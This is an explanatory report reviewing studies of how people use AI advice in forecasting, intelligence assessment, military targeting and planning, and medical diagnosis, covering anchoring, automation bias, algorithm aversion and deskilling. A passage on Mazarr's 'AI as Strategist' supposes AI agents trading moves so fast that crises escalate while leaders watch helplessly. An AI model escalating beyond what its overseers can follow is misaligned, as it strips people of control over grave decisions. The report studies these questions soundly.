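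How people use an AI's advice may matter as much as who they are. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, had 77 students and other adults forecast questions from the betting site Polymarket. People without AI had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.147, and the models alone scored 0.055. Participants who largely adopted the model's answer scored 0.104. Nine who used the model to check a guess they had already made scored 0.317, worse than always answering 50%. Another nine, who reasoned back and forth with it, scored 0.038. Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, so the best group may have contained better forecasters. She presents the work as a pilot, and its main value is to show that an average across AI users can hide large differences between them.

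More accurate forecasts may not produce better results. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a field study in a bakery business where AI support made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. A manager can't determine from a sales forecast alone how much unsold bread is worth risking to avoid an empty shelf.

### Anchoring on the first number

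Anchoring is the pull of an initial number on later estimates, even when the number is arbitrary. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely replicated findings about human decisions. It could determine whether the minister buys the reserve. Suppose she would put the chance of an epidemic at 10% before reading the draft outlook. If she then averaged her figure with the draft's 20%, she would get 15%, which is below her threshold of 16.7%, and she would not buy. If she read the draft first and lowered its figure only to 18%, she would buy.

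If an AI system has a better forecasting record than a manager, she should move her forecast towards the system's, perhaps most of the way. Anchoring is only the part of such a shift that the number would cause even if it carried no information. Neither the Nvidia trial nor Schoenegger's experiment measures that part separately, and the Nvidia executives had written down their own forecasts before they saw ChatGPT's.

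Language models are also prone to anchoring, according to research summarised in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026). If the minister writes in her prompt that she thinks the risk is about 10%, the draft's estimate may shift towards 10%, and she may take the agreement as confirmation.

### Detail mistaken for evidence

Çelebi's account of the Nvidia trial suggests that ChatGPT's detailed, confident answers impressed many of the executives. The trial did not test this explanation, but Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested a similar one. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, and had 72 experts and 156 volunteers screen 48 applications on global health. The screeners had no AI help for some applications, and for others they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject, either alone or with written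 reasons.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Passed without AI | Passed with bare recommendation | Passed with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on factual grounds | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Reject as a matter of judgment | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

The AI's reasons made a clear difference only in the bottom row, where screeners had no simple fact to check, and they did not improve the choices. Outside judges gave higher ratings to the applications selected by screeners who saw recommendations without reasons than to those selected by screeners who had no AI or who saw reasons. Lane's team stresses that a language model's stated reasons are plausible text, not a record of how it reached its recommendation. *AutoAnalysis* found larger gains in experiments where the AI gave explanations, but those experiments also differed in other ways, whereas Lane's team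 randomly varied whether screeners saw reasons within one task.

A recommendation can also be right for the wrong reasons. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes an audit of a screening tool that the organisation later used. Staff agreed with 70 of the 80 decisions they checked. Yet they thought at least one of the tool's listed reasons was wrong for 53% of the applications that both they and the tool rejected. A minister who checks only whether a recommendation seems sensible could repeat a false reason to parliament.

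Pictures can have a similar effect to prose. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes a study by Virginia Leavell, Paul Leonardi and colleagues of two planning organisations in the western United States, which they call Ocean and Mountain. Both used UrbanSim, a simulation tool that uses machine learning but is not a chatbot. It projects the effects of policies 20 years ahead, down to single plots of land. The researchers did 110 interviews and watched the planners and modellers at work for more than 72 hours.

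Ocean's planners showed the public detailed 3D graphics and spoke of what "will happen". Mountain's planners used ordinary charts, left out much of the detail, and kept discussion of what people wanted for the region separate from the modelling. Ocean's audiences came to treat the projection as the future and saw little need for planners to interpret it, while Mountain's continued to treat it as one possibility. The software made the reaction of Ocean's audiences more likely, because its highly speculative scenarios looked as polished as its more reliable ones.

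The two organisations may have differed in more than their graphics, and the study measured how audiences regarded the projections, not whether they came true. Mountain's restraint also included limiting public involvement in the modelling, which left people with less to challenge. Still, the danger applies to written drafts. If the minister's outlook described the epidemic week by week, she might forget that it gave an 80% chance of no such epidemic within three years.

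### Losing the argument with colleagues

The researchers' interpretation is that the discussion groups in the Nvidia trial may have improved because people heard other views and did not want to look naive in front of their peers, a pressure ChatGPT users did not face. But groups of managers can also talk each other into a shared mistake.

There is evidence that AI can replace some of what colleagues contribute. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, worked on real product problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. But people can develop a good product idea without anyone saying that a forecast is too high, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot can replace a sceptical colleague.

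### When everyone consults similar models

A minister who receives the same 20% from her ministry, the treasury and an outside consultant may feel that three sources have confirmed it. If all three asked similar models, she has learned little more than she would have from one. Averaging forecasts works because individual errors partly cancel, and shared errors do not. If n unbiased forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the expected squared error of their average, as a fraction of one forecaster's, is

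r + (1 − r)/n

Averaging forecasts from ten people whose errors are unrelated reduces the squared error to 10% of one forecaster's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to 82%.

Models from one family agree closely. In the Kickstarter study, rankings by most versions of GPT-5 correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.97, while the three investors agreed far less. Some of the models' agreement came from being right, so these figures overstate how much their errors overlap. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, notes that a weaker forecaster with different errors can add more to a group than a stronger one who repeats what the group already has. It also reports that letting models deliberate improved accuracy in groups of different models but not among copies of the same one.

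People can supply some of the missing variety. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Abels and Lenaerts, who found that mixed groups of people and language models outperformed groups of either alone. People were individually less accurate than the models but more varied. This finding supports human forecasts more strongly than the Kickstarter merger does, but only if people form their views before they read the draft.

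Convergence could make group forecasts worse, but this has not yet been proven. Schoenegger and colleagues expected that giving everyone the same assistant would worsen the group's median forecast, and found no consistent effect. They used only six questions, though, and the result changed when they left out the one about Bitcoin.

### Executives, students and crowd workers

Much of this evidence comes from students and from people paid to do small online tasks, and executives may respond differently. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, so studies that rely on them may understate the benefit to professionals. But expertise offered little protection against persuasive text in the MIT Solve experiment. When the AI rejected an application as a matter of judgment, written reasons swayed experts about as much as they swayed volunteers.

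Executives may also be more optimistic than other readers to begin with. Chochoiek, Rosendahl Huber and Sloof (2025) surveyed 2,404 people, rewarding accurate answers, and found that managers and entrepreneurs were more optimistic on average than employees (*Optimism and Overconfidence of Strategic Decision Makers*). An optimistic draft could therefore do more harm in a boardroom than in a laboratory. None of these studies directly tested how optimistic readers respond to optimistic drafts, and the executives who discussed Nvidia with their peers became more cautious.

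The Nvidia trial remains the most direct test of executives revising their own forecasts. It is good evidence that a chatbot can change those forecasts, but weak evidence that it generally makes them less accurate. The Kickstarter study gives stronger reason to doubt that managers can improve a good model's ranking, but the managers in it never saw that ranking. A convincing test would give senior leaders drafts from a current system on questions from their own work, and track enough outcomes that the result does not depend on one share price.

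## What do studies of intelligence analysts and military officers show?

Intelligence services have long faced the central problem of AI drafts, which is that a leader with little time must decide how far to trust a conclusion she can't check herself. The services' methods for handling this problem offer a standard for judging AI drafts. Researchers have also begun to test how analysts and officers respond to AI. Most of the tests concern targets or news reports, which are very different from strategy, but they give little support to the fear that officers simply approve whatever a machine recommends.

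### From the analyst to the minister

Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) divide the British intelligence process into four stages in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Someone in government asks for information, the intelligence agencies collect it, analysts combine it with everything else known on the subject, and the finished assessment goes to the people who decide. The stages overlap, and a reader's questions often start a new round.

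Analysts have to state the limits of an assessment because its readers rarely see the raw material. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Lord Butler's 2004 review found that several key judgments of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, had not reflected how limited the underlying intelligence was. Butler wanted assessments that separated fact from interpretation and speculation, and a culture that encouraged challenge. Sir John Chilcot's 2016 inquiry added that readers of assessments should debate grave decisions collectively and understand how robust the evidence is.

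For this reason, services usually state a probability and a level of confidence separately. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reproduces NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10 to 40%. Confidence is high when good information comes from several kinds of source, and low when the information is fragmentary or comes from a dubious source. The health minister's 20% chance of an epidemic could rest on a century of records or on one report from one clinic. In the second case, she may want to pay for more information before she pays for the reserve. But her threshold for buying the reserve is 16.7%, which falls within the range for "unlikely", so she can't tell from that word alone whether to buy.

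Dissent matters for a similar reason. Suppose five analysts put the chance at 5%, well below the minister's threshold, and five put it at 35%, well above it. Their average is 20%, which none of them believes. If they disagree because of something she can check, such as whether a new virus spreads before symptoms appear, she would do better to check it than to act on the average.

An AI system can write sentences about confidence and dissent as easily as any others, so Hughes and colleagues leave the analyst responsible for them. In their scheme, the analyst reduces a system's error rates and the origin of its training data to two measures, accuracy and past consistency, and combines those into a single rating. That rating informs the usual wording on probability and confidence. A minister can use the resulting sentence, but she won't learn, for example, that nobody has tested the system on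 epidemics unless the analyst thinks to tell her.

### What senior British officials asked about AI

The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for the British government, and GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, commissioned the Turing study. Between June 2023 and January 2024, Hughes and her co-authors interviewed or held focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials from several departments responded to a fictional threat to an election. The officials received assessments that drew on output from an invented machine-learning system for classifying material.

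They examined this intelligence much more closely than they would an ordinary source. A few asked how well the system had performed, how its makers had trained it and who had evaluated it. All were uncomfortable with a model that nobody could interpret, and they wanted other sources to corroborate it. They trusted AI more for detecting events than for explaining them. Most thought its output justified further investigation but was not enough by itself to justify high-stakes action.

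Expertise also affected who took part. Officials who understood the technology led the conversation, and others dropped out of parts of it. One said afterwards, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." This is as worrying for accountability as blind trust, because an official who can't question the evidence leaves the judgment to whoever can. Hughes and colleagues mention an earlier example that didn't involve AI. Britain's Covid-19 inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, had struggled with the terms and statistics in his scientific advice.

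The study makes six recommendations. The head of the analysts' profession should write guidance on how to express uncertainty that comes from AI and when to tell readers that AI contributed. Assessments should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical detail available on request. The government should find out what training analysts need, offer decision-makers basic briefings on AI, and add short, optional expert briefings just before grave decisions that depend on AI. It should also set up formal accreditation for AI systems.

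Participants generally thought that most final reports need only state that AI was used, and that some need not mention it at all. One interviewee feared that details about a tool would lead readers to give it too much weight. But a reader who doesn't know that AI was involved can't ask any of the questions that the 16 officials asked. According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior leaders in Israel did not indicate whether intelligence came from human analysts or machines.

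Hughes and colleagues see risks in avoiding AI, too. British standards require analysts to cover the available evidence comprehensively, and an agency that refuses to use AI may miss patterns in data that no human team could read. Their exercise was small, the officials knew that researchers were watching, and the system was fictional and unproven. Officials who now use chatbots every day might ask fewer questions. The researchers expected growing familiarity to reduce the demand for assurance, whether or not the systems' performance justified it.

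### Cadets and bad advice

The officials in that exercise never had to act on wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which some of the advice was wrong. In it, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters made the recommendation right or wrong at random and described its source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

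Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. The first row of the table comes from the practice rounds. The other rows cover the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all AI-advised trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
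| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all AI-advised trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. The gap remained after Kahn and her co-authors controlled for skill in the practice rounds, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, but hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers. The public made little distinction in either case.

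Kahn and colleagues call the bottom row algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than the alternative. They conclude that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The counts make this conclusion doubtful. Their method was supposed to include only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, would produce about 524 AI-advised trials, and the published percentages are based on 516. The 44.4% therefore seems to include many cadets who had nothing to change because they were right the first time and agreed with the AI. The figures for following wrong advice don't have this problem, since they count only cadets who switched to a wrong answer.

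It is also unclear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches them about AI, but they also took the test in 2025, whereas the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The test did not cover errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Horowitz told Defense One, in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

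### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closer to real military practice in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system that recommends strike targets, and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

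Shereshevsky (2026) describes this result in more detail in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The difference disappeared when they were given more detailed information about the basis for the recommendation. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias (relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants), but he stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

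The comparison measures trust in AI relative to trust in people, so someone who approved too many strikes from both sources would show no bias towards the machine. The disappearance of the gap also does not prove that explanations improved decisions, because higher approval is an improvement only if the recommendations deserved it. According to the abstract, explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. In the MIT Solve experiment, however, written reasons made screeners more likely to follow an AI's rejections without improving their choices. An explanation can correct unfair distrust, but it can also make a bad recommendation more convincing.

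A study by the Australian Army Research Centre also gives some support to the idea that people may disregard AI. It put participants through realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. The findings suggest that people may give no weight to what an AI tool provides, contrary to what researchers usually assume.

### From targets to strategy

Identifying a target differs from forming a strategy because an aircraft is either friendly or hostile, and the experimenter knows which. Deciding on a strike is harder, but it still means approving or refusing a single proposal. A commander forming a strategy has to decide what the campaign is for, which options to consider and how much destruction to accept, and nobody has the correct answer. *Artificial intelligence in war*, from Brookings, makes a related distinction: machines may replace people where a problem is well defined and relevant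 data are plentiful, but military problems tend to be ambiguous and their data sparse.

Some of the findings probably still apply to strategy. The cadets responded to information about how well their adviser had been tested, and a minister could be given the same information about the system that drafts her forecasts. The Israeli personnel were warier of AI when more lives were at stake, which suggests that a leader's reliance on AI in routine matters is a poor guide to what she'll do in a crisis. The error rates should not be applied to strategy, because a cadet can check an answer by looking at the wings again, and a minister has no similar way to check a forecast about the next three years.

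In October 2023, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, for *AI, trust, and the war room*. He asked how far they would trust AI under randomly varied conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for systems with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with moderate precision. Officers also trusted AI more when it collected intelligence than when it carried out strikes, and more when international rules governed it. The survey is less direct evidence about strategic decisions than Lushenko suggests, because his scenarios describe a technology that the army uses in a large war, not an adviser that drafts the plan. The officers also reported attitudes rather than accepting or rejecting actual advice.

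For strategy, an organisation's rules for using AI may matter more than how individual operators use it. Kahn and colleagues argue that an organisation can over-rely on AI even if none of its members do, because its procedures may require them to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. They discuss Lavender, an Israeli system that searches for suspected combatants. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to review each target were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. When commanders set that level, they decide how many mistakes to tolerate, and their decision applies to every later case.

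Shereshevsky compares a human process that might find 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. The laws of war permit an army to attack lawful targets but don't oblige it to, and armies have often held back simply because they could not find or strike them all. He argues that AI removes this limit and pushes practice towards the legal maximum. A person could carefully approve every strike, and the war could still grow far beyond the scale any leader had chosen. He offers this as theory, and he leaves open whether armies in a bitter war would cause as much destruction without AI. If he is right, leaders who review recommendations one at a time still need to decide how much force to use overall.

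### Analysts with fifty articles and half an hour

The deepCOM experiment, which Nitzl and colleagues ran at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, tested analysis itself. The participants were German soldiers, most of them studying intelligence, and the results cover 29 of them. Each had 50 news articles to use in analyzing the April 2017 sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria, which killed at least 86 people. About a third of the articles were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing, and a third were unrelated.

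Fourteen participants had deepCOM, a tool that answered questions about the articles, summarised them, and tagged names, places and dates. The other fifteen had an ordinary keyword search. Everyone had 25 minutes to answer a commander's questions and five more to judge how likely various statements were. The answers that counted as correct came from seven experienced analysts, who worked without AI or a time limit and took almost four hours on average.

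The AI group averaged 18.2 points and the other group 11.5. The gain came mainly from questions with short factual answers, such as who controlled the town. On questions that called for an argument, the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group's probabilities were also somewhat closer to the experts', but its confidence ratings were not.

Two of the questions had a false premise. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed, and the other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The correct answer to both was none, but DeepCOM's search gave a wrong answer each time because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. Newer models are probably better at rejecting a false premise, but the error still shows how an analyst who chooses the wrong question can receive a false finding with a source attached.

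One of Nitzl's co-authors works for the German AI company Aleph Alpha, and the groups were small. An answer could also match those of the seven German military analysts and still be wrong, especially about an event that Syria, Russia and Iran explained differently from the Western governments. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that AI helps people under time pressure find facts in a pile of documents. It is much weaker evidence that AI helps them weigh conflicting accounts, the harder part of an assessment.

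### A staff of fourteen against a staff of two

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an instructor and a student at the US Army Command and General Staff College, describes an exercise that came closer to planning. In mission analysis, a military staff studies its orders and works out the tasks, constraints, assumptions and risks. It then writes a statement of the problem the commander has to solve. Much of this work is choosing the question, one of the seven parts of strategic judgment.

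Fourteen students did the work by hand in about five hours. Two others built AI agents on a platform from the software company Palantir and finished in two hours, including an hour of set-up. That is 4 person-hours instead of about 70. According to the article, the AI briefing was 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. The article also describes the AI's problem and mission statements as clearer and more concise than the students'.

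These percentages are weak evidence. The college ran the comparison once, and the article doesn't say who scored the briefings or whether they knew which was which. Scoring by resemblance also penalises an AI briefing for differing from the human one, even where the AI briefing is better. The agents ran on models about as capable as GPT-4.1, and newer systems are more capable, so the missing maps may no longer be a problem.

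The missing risk assessments are more instructive. The article traces them to gaps in the two students' instructions to the agents. A leader reading a polished briefing might not notice a missing topic. The agent that compiled the final slides would not have caught it either, since it saw only the other agents' output, not the original orders. The article also acknowledges sceptics' objection that coherent AI text can hide conflicts between priorities that a human staff would bring out by arguing, and it responds that people should validate the output. Two people checking a finished text may still have less to argue about than fourteen who had to write one. The exercise did not test what either group understood at the end.

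*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes an earlier trial at Fort Leavenworth in which one team of eight army officers planned by hand and another used software aids. The experimenters wanted to know whether the aids would make planning mechanical and the plans predictable to an enemy. They found no evidence of mechanical planning. That is mildly reassuring, but with only two teams, any difference between the plans could have come from the officers rather than the aids.

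### Models as strategists

In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026), of the research organisation RAND, went further and removed the human planner. He gave strategy scenarios to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, had the models react to one another's moves, and then discussed the lessons with them. He describes a possible world in which AI agents trade dozens of moves a day in search of advantage, and even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves. He fears that leaders would watch helplessly, afraid to intervene because the exchange was moving too fast.

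Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because it comes from a small number of scenarios and a few models. He reports no comparison with human players, who also escalate crises they know are dangerous, so his trials can't show that AI is a more reckless strategist. They do identify a loss that accuracy would not prevent, which is the loss of time to deliberate. If a rival's system answers within minutes, a minister who takes a day to reflect may find that the situation has changed before she can use her formal authority to commit her country.

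### Framing before analysis

In all the experiments with analysts and officers, someone had already set the task. Some in the American intelligence profession worry that generative AI affects an analysis earlier, when people are still deciding what the problem is. Previous technology mostly gave analysts more data or let them process it faster. A language model also proposes hypotheses, summarises and builds a narrative, so it can influence which explanations an analyst considers. A colleague can do this too, but a model can do it at every step and for every analyst in an agency.

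Suppose an official asks a model why a neighbouring country is buying protective equipment. The model offers three explanations, all involving a coming epidemic. She may examine each one carefully and never consider that the country is preparing for a chemical attack. Checking the draft for errors would not reveal the omission, because every sentence in it could be true.

None of the studies described here tested this argument by comparing the problems that analysts define with and without AI. It is plausible, given how first numbers and written reasons influence people, but a model might equally widen the search by suggesting a possibility that a tired team had missed. Some of the analysts Hughes and colleagues interviewed wanted to use AI this way, to challenge assessments and offer alternative views.

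The argument is sometimes paired with a stronger claim, that AI cannot think and can generate only patterns, not new knowledge. Language models' descriptions of themselves are sometimes cited as support, but they are poor evidence because they may simply repeat what people have written about such systems. The claim also fits badly with what AI can now do. A mathematician working with Claude found the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is new knowledge by any ordinary standard. Whether a model has anything like human intuition or feeling is a separate question and doesn't settle how good its analysis is. The worry about framing doesn't depend on the claim, since a system that reasons well would probably have more influence over how analysts see a problem than one that reasons badly.

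Five proposals accompany the argument:

- Analysts should mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts they used.
- Agencies should protect dissent, devil's advocacy and the search for alternative explanations.
- They should combine several models with human judgment, so that everyone doesn't arrive at the same answer.
- They should teach analysts about invented facts, bias and overconfidence in AI output.
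- They should keep logs and review cases in which an AI-derived judgment led to a mistake.

The second proposal restates what Butler wanted after Iraq, and the third will achieve little if the models make the same errors. The first conflicts with the view of most participants in the Turing study, who thought that final reports rarely need such detail. Keeping the full record with the analysts and sending the minister a short note whenever AI shaped a central judgment could reconcile the two. If the worry is framing, however, the most useful entry in that record would be the questions and explanations the analyst wrote down before opening the AI system, which none of the five proposals includes.

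## What does medicine show about gains from AI and loss of skill?

The analysts and officers in those experiments worked for minutes or hours, and researchers could rarely compare their judgments with what later happened. Medicine has better data. Doctors have used AI on tens of thousands of real patients, and biopsies and later diagnoses reveal many of their mistakes. In a few hospitals, researchers have also measured how well doctors perform without the AI. There is strong evidence that AI helps doctors find more disease, but the evidence that using it makes them worse at working without it comes mainly from one Polish study, and follow-up studies have not confirmed that finding.

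### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI support. The AI sorted examinations for reading by one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, adds the detection rates from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

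| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading work also fell by 44%. The third row follows from the first two, since 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) is 80.5%. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet the totals were 7.95 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.76 without. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found later anyway, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or such overdiagnosis, so the gain in health may be smaller than the gain in detection. The trial ruled out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers, as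 it was designed to do, but the apparent 12% reduction could be due to chance.

The trial shows that a screening programme using AI can cut its expert reading by nearly half without finding fewer cancers. It can't show what the radiologists added, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone.

AI has also helped doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. With AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, no randomised trial has yet shown that finding more adenomas with AI leads to fewer bowel cancers or deaths.

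### Diagnosis with a language model

Diagnosing a patient from many symptoms and test results is closer to most strategic work than spotting a growth on a screen is. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works. Graders who didn't know who had used it scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

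*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a similar trial in Pakistan. All 58 doctors who finished it had first taken a course on AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* tested 68 students. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to some of these and displayed suggestions.

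| Participants | Measure | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American doctors (Goh and colleagues) | Quality of reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| AI-trained doctors in Pakistan | Quality of reasoning | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% |
| Medical students | Correct first diagnosis | 32.4% | 77.5% | Not given |
| Spanish family doctors (Cusacovich and colleagues) | Correct diagnosis among up to three | 62.3% | 74.6% | Not given |

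Sánchez concludes that AI helps doctors with narrow detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. But his review counts only Goh's trial as a test of open-ended diagnosis, and the other three trials in the table are evidence against his conclusion. Those three trials also have weaknesses. In the Spanish study, the doctors working without AI had no reference works either, and at least one of the study's authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

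The doctors in Goh's study may have gained so little because few knew the tool, with only eight of the 50 using a chatbot at least weekly. They also started from a much higher score than the doctors in Pakistan, which left less room to improve. The course in Pakistan may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

In both trials that tested the AI alone, it outscored the doctors who were using it. This doesn't mean that a clinic could do without doctors, because Goh's team gave the model a complete written case and a prompt they had refined over several attempts. In practice, someone has to question and examine the patient first. But once the facts were on paper, the doctors' contribution lowered the average score.

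### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of how well doctors catch an AI's errors. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six cases and could choose whether to consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. About 70% of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

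Doctors who received sound AI suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those who received suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not affect scores on the three cases without them, they lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points. The trial is good evidence that training does not make doctors immune to automation bias. It can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none, because every doctor had access to the AI.

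Counting how often people agree with a machine's mistakes overstates automation bias, because people make some of the same mistakes on their own. When the Spanish assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Much of the agreement therefore came from mistakes that doctors would have made anyway, and the remaining 17 points could be chance. Similarly, a match between a minister's view and a mistaken AI draft doesn't prove that she copied it.

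Sánchez describes a more dramatic result with 27 radiologists, who believed that a new AI product was rating the mammograms they were reading. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures probably exaggerate the danger in an ordinary clinic, because the ratings were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use and no patient depended on the outcome.

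In another experiment in Sánchez's review, wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. Sánchez suggests that people follow bad advice when checking it takes a lot of effort. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the West Point experiment, where cadets who could see the aircraft's wings seldom followed wrong advice.

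### When the doctor improves on the machine

Suppose that a system is right in a share a of cases. The doctor corrects a share c of its errors, but also wrongly overrules a share s of its correct answers. Together they are right in

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

of cases. The doctor improves on the machine only if the errors she corrects outnumber the correct answers she spoils, which happens when a is below c/(c + s).

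The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the AI's wrong ratings, and the inexperienced ones corrected 19.8%. If both groups also overruled 5% of its correct ratings (an invented figure), the accuracy of an AI that is right 85% of the time would rise to 87.6% with the experienced radiologists and fall to 83.7% with the inexperienced ones. The experienced group would stop improving accuracy once the AI was right about 90% of the time, and the inexperienced group once it was right about 80% of the time. So as an AI system improves, doctors whose skill hasn't changed can start to make its results worse.

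AI prompts can also change how many of the AI's errors a doctor catches. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts but only 39% with them. The study was small, and its test set contained unusually many AI errors. If the result holds, an employer who tests reviewers without the AI will overestimate how many AI errors they will catch when they use it.

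### The Polish colonoscopy study

Deskilling would show up as worse work when the AI is absent. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this among 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days but not others.

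The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the AI system was introduced, doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre, they found an adenoma or cancer in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

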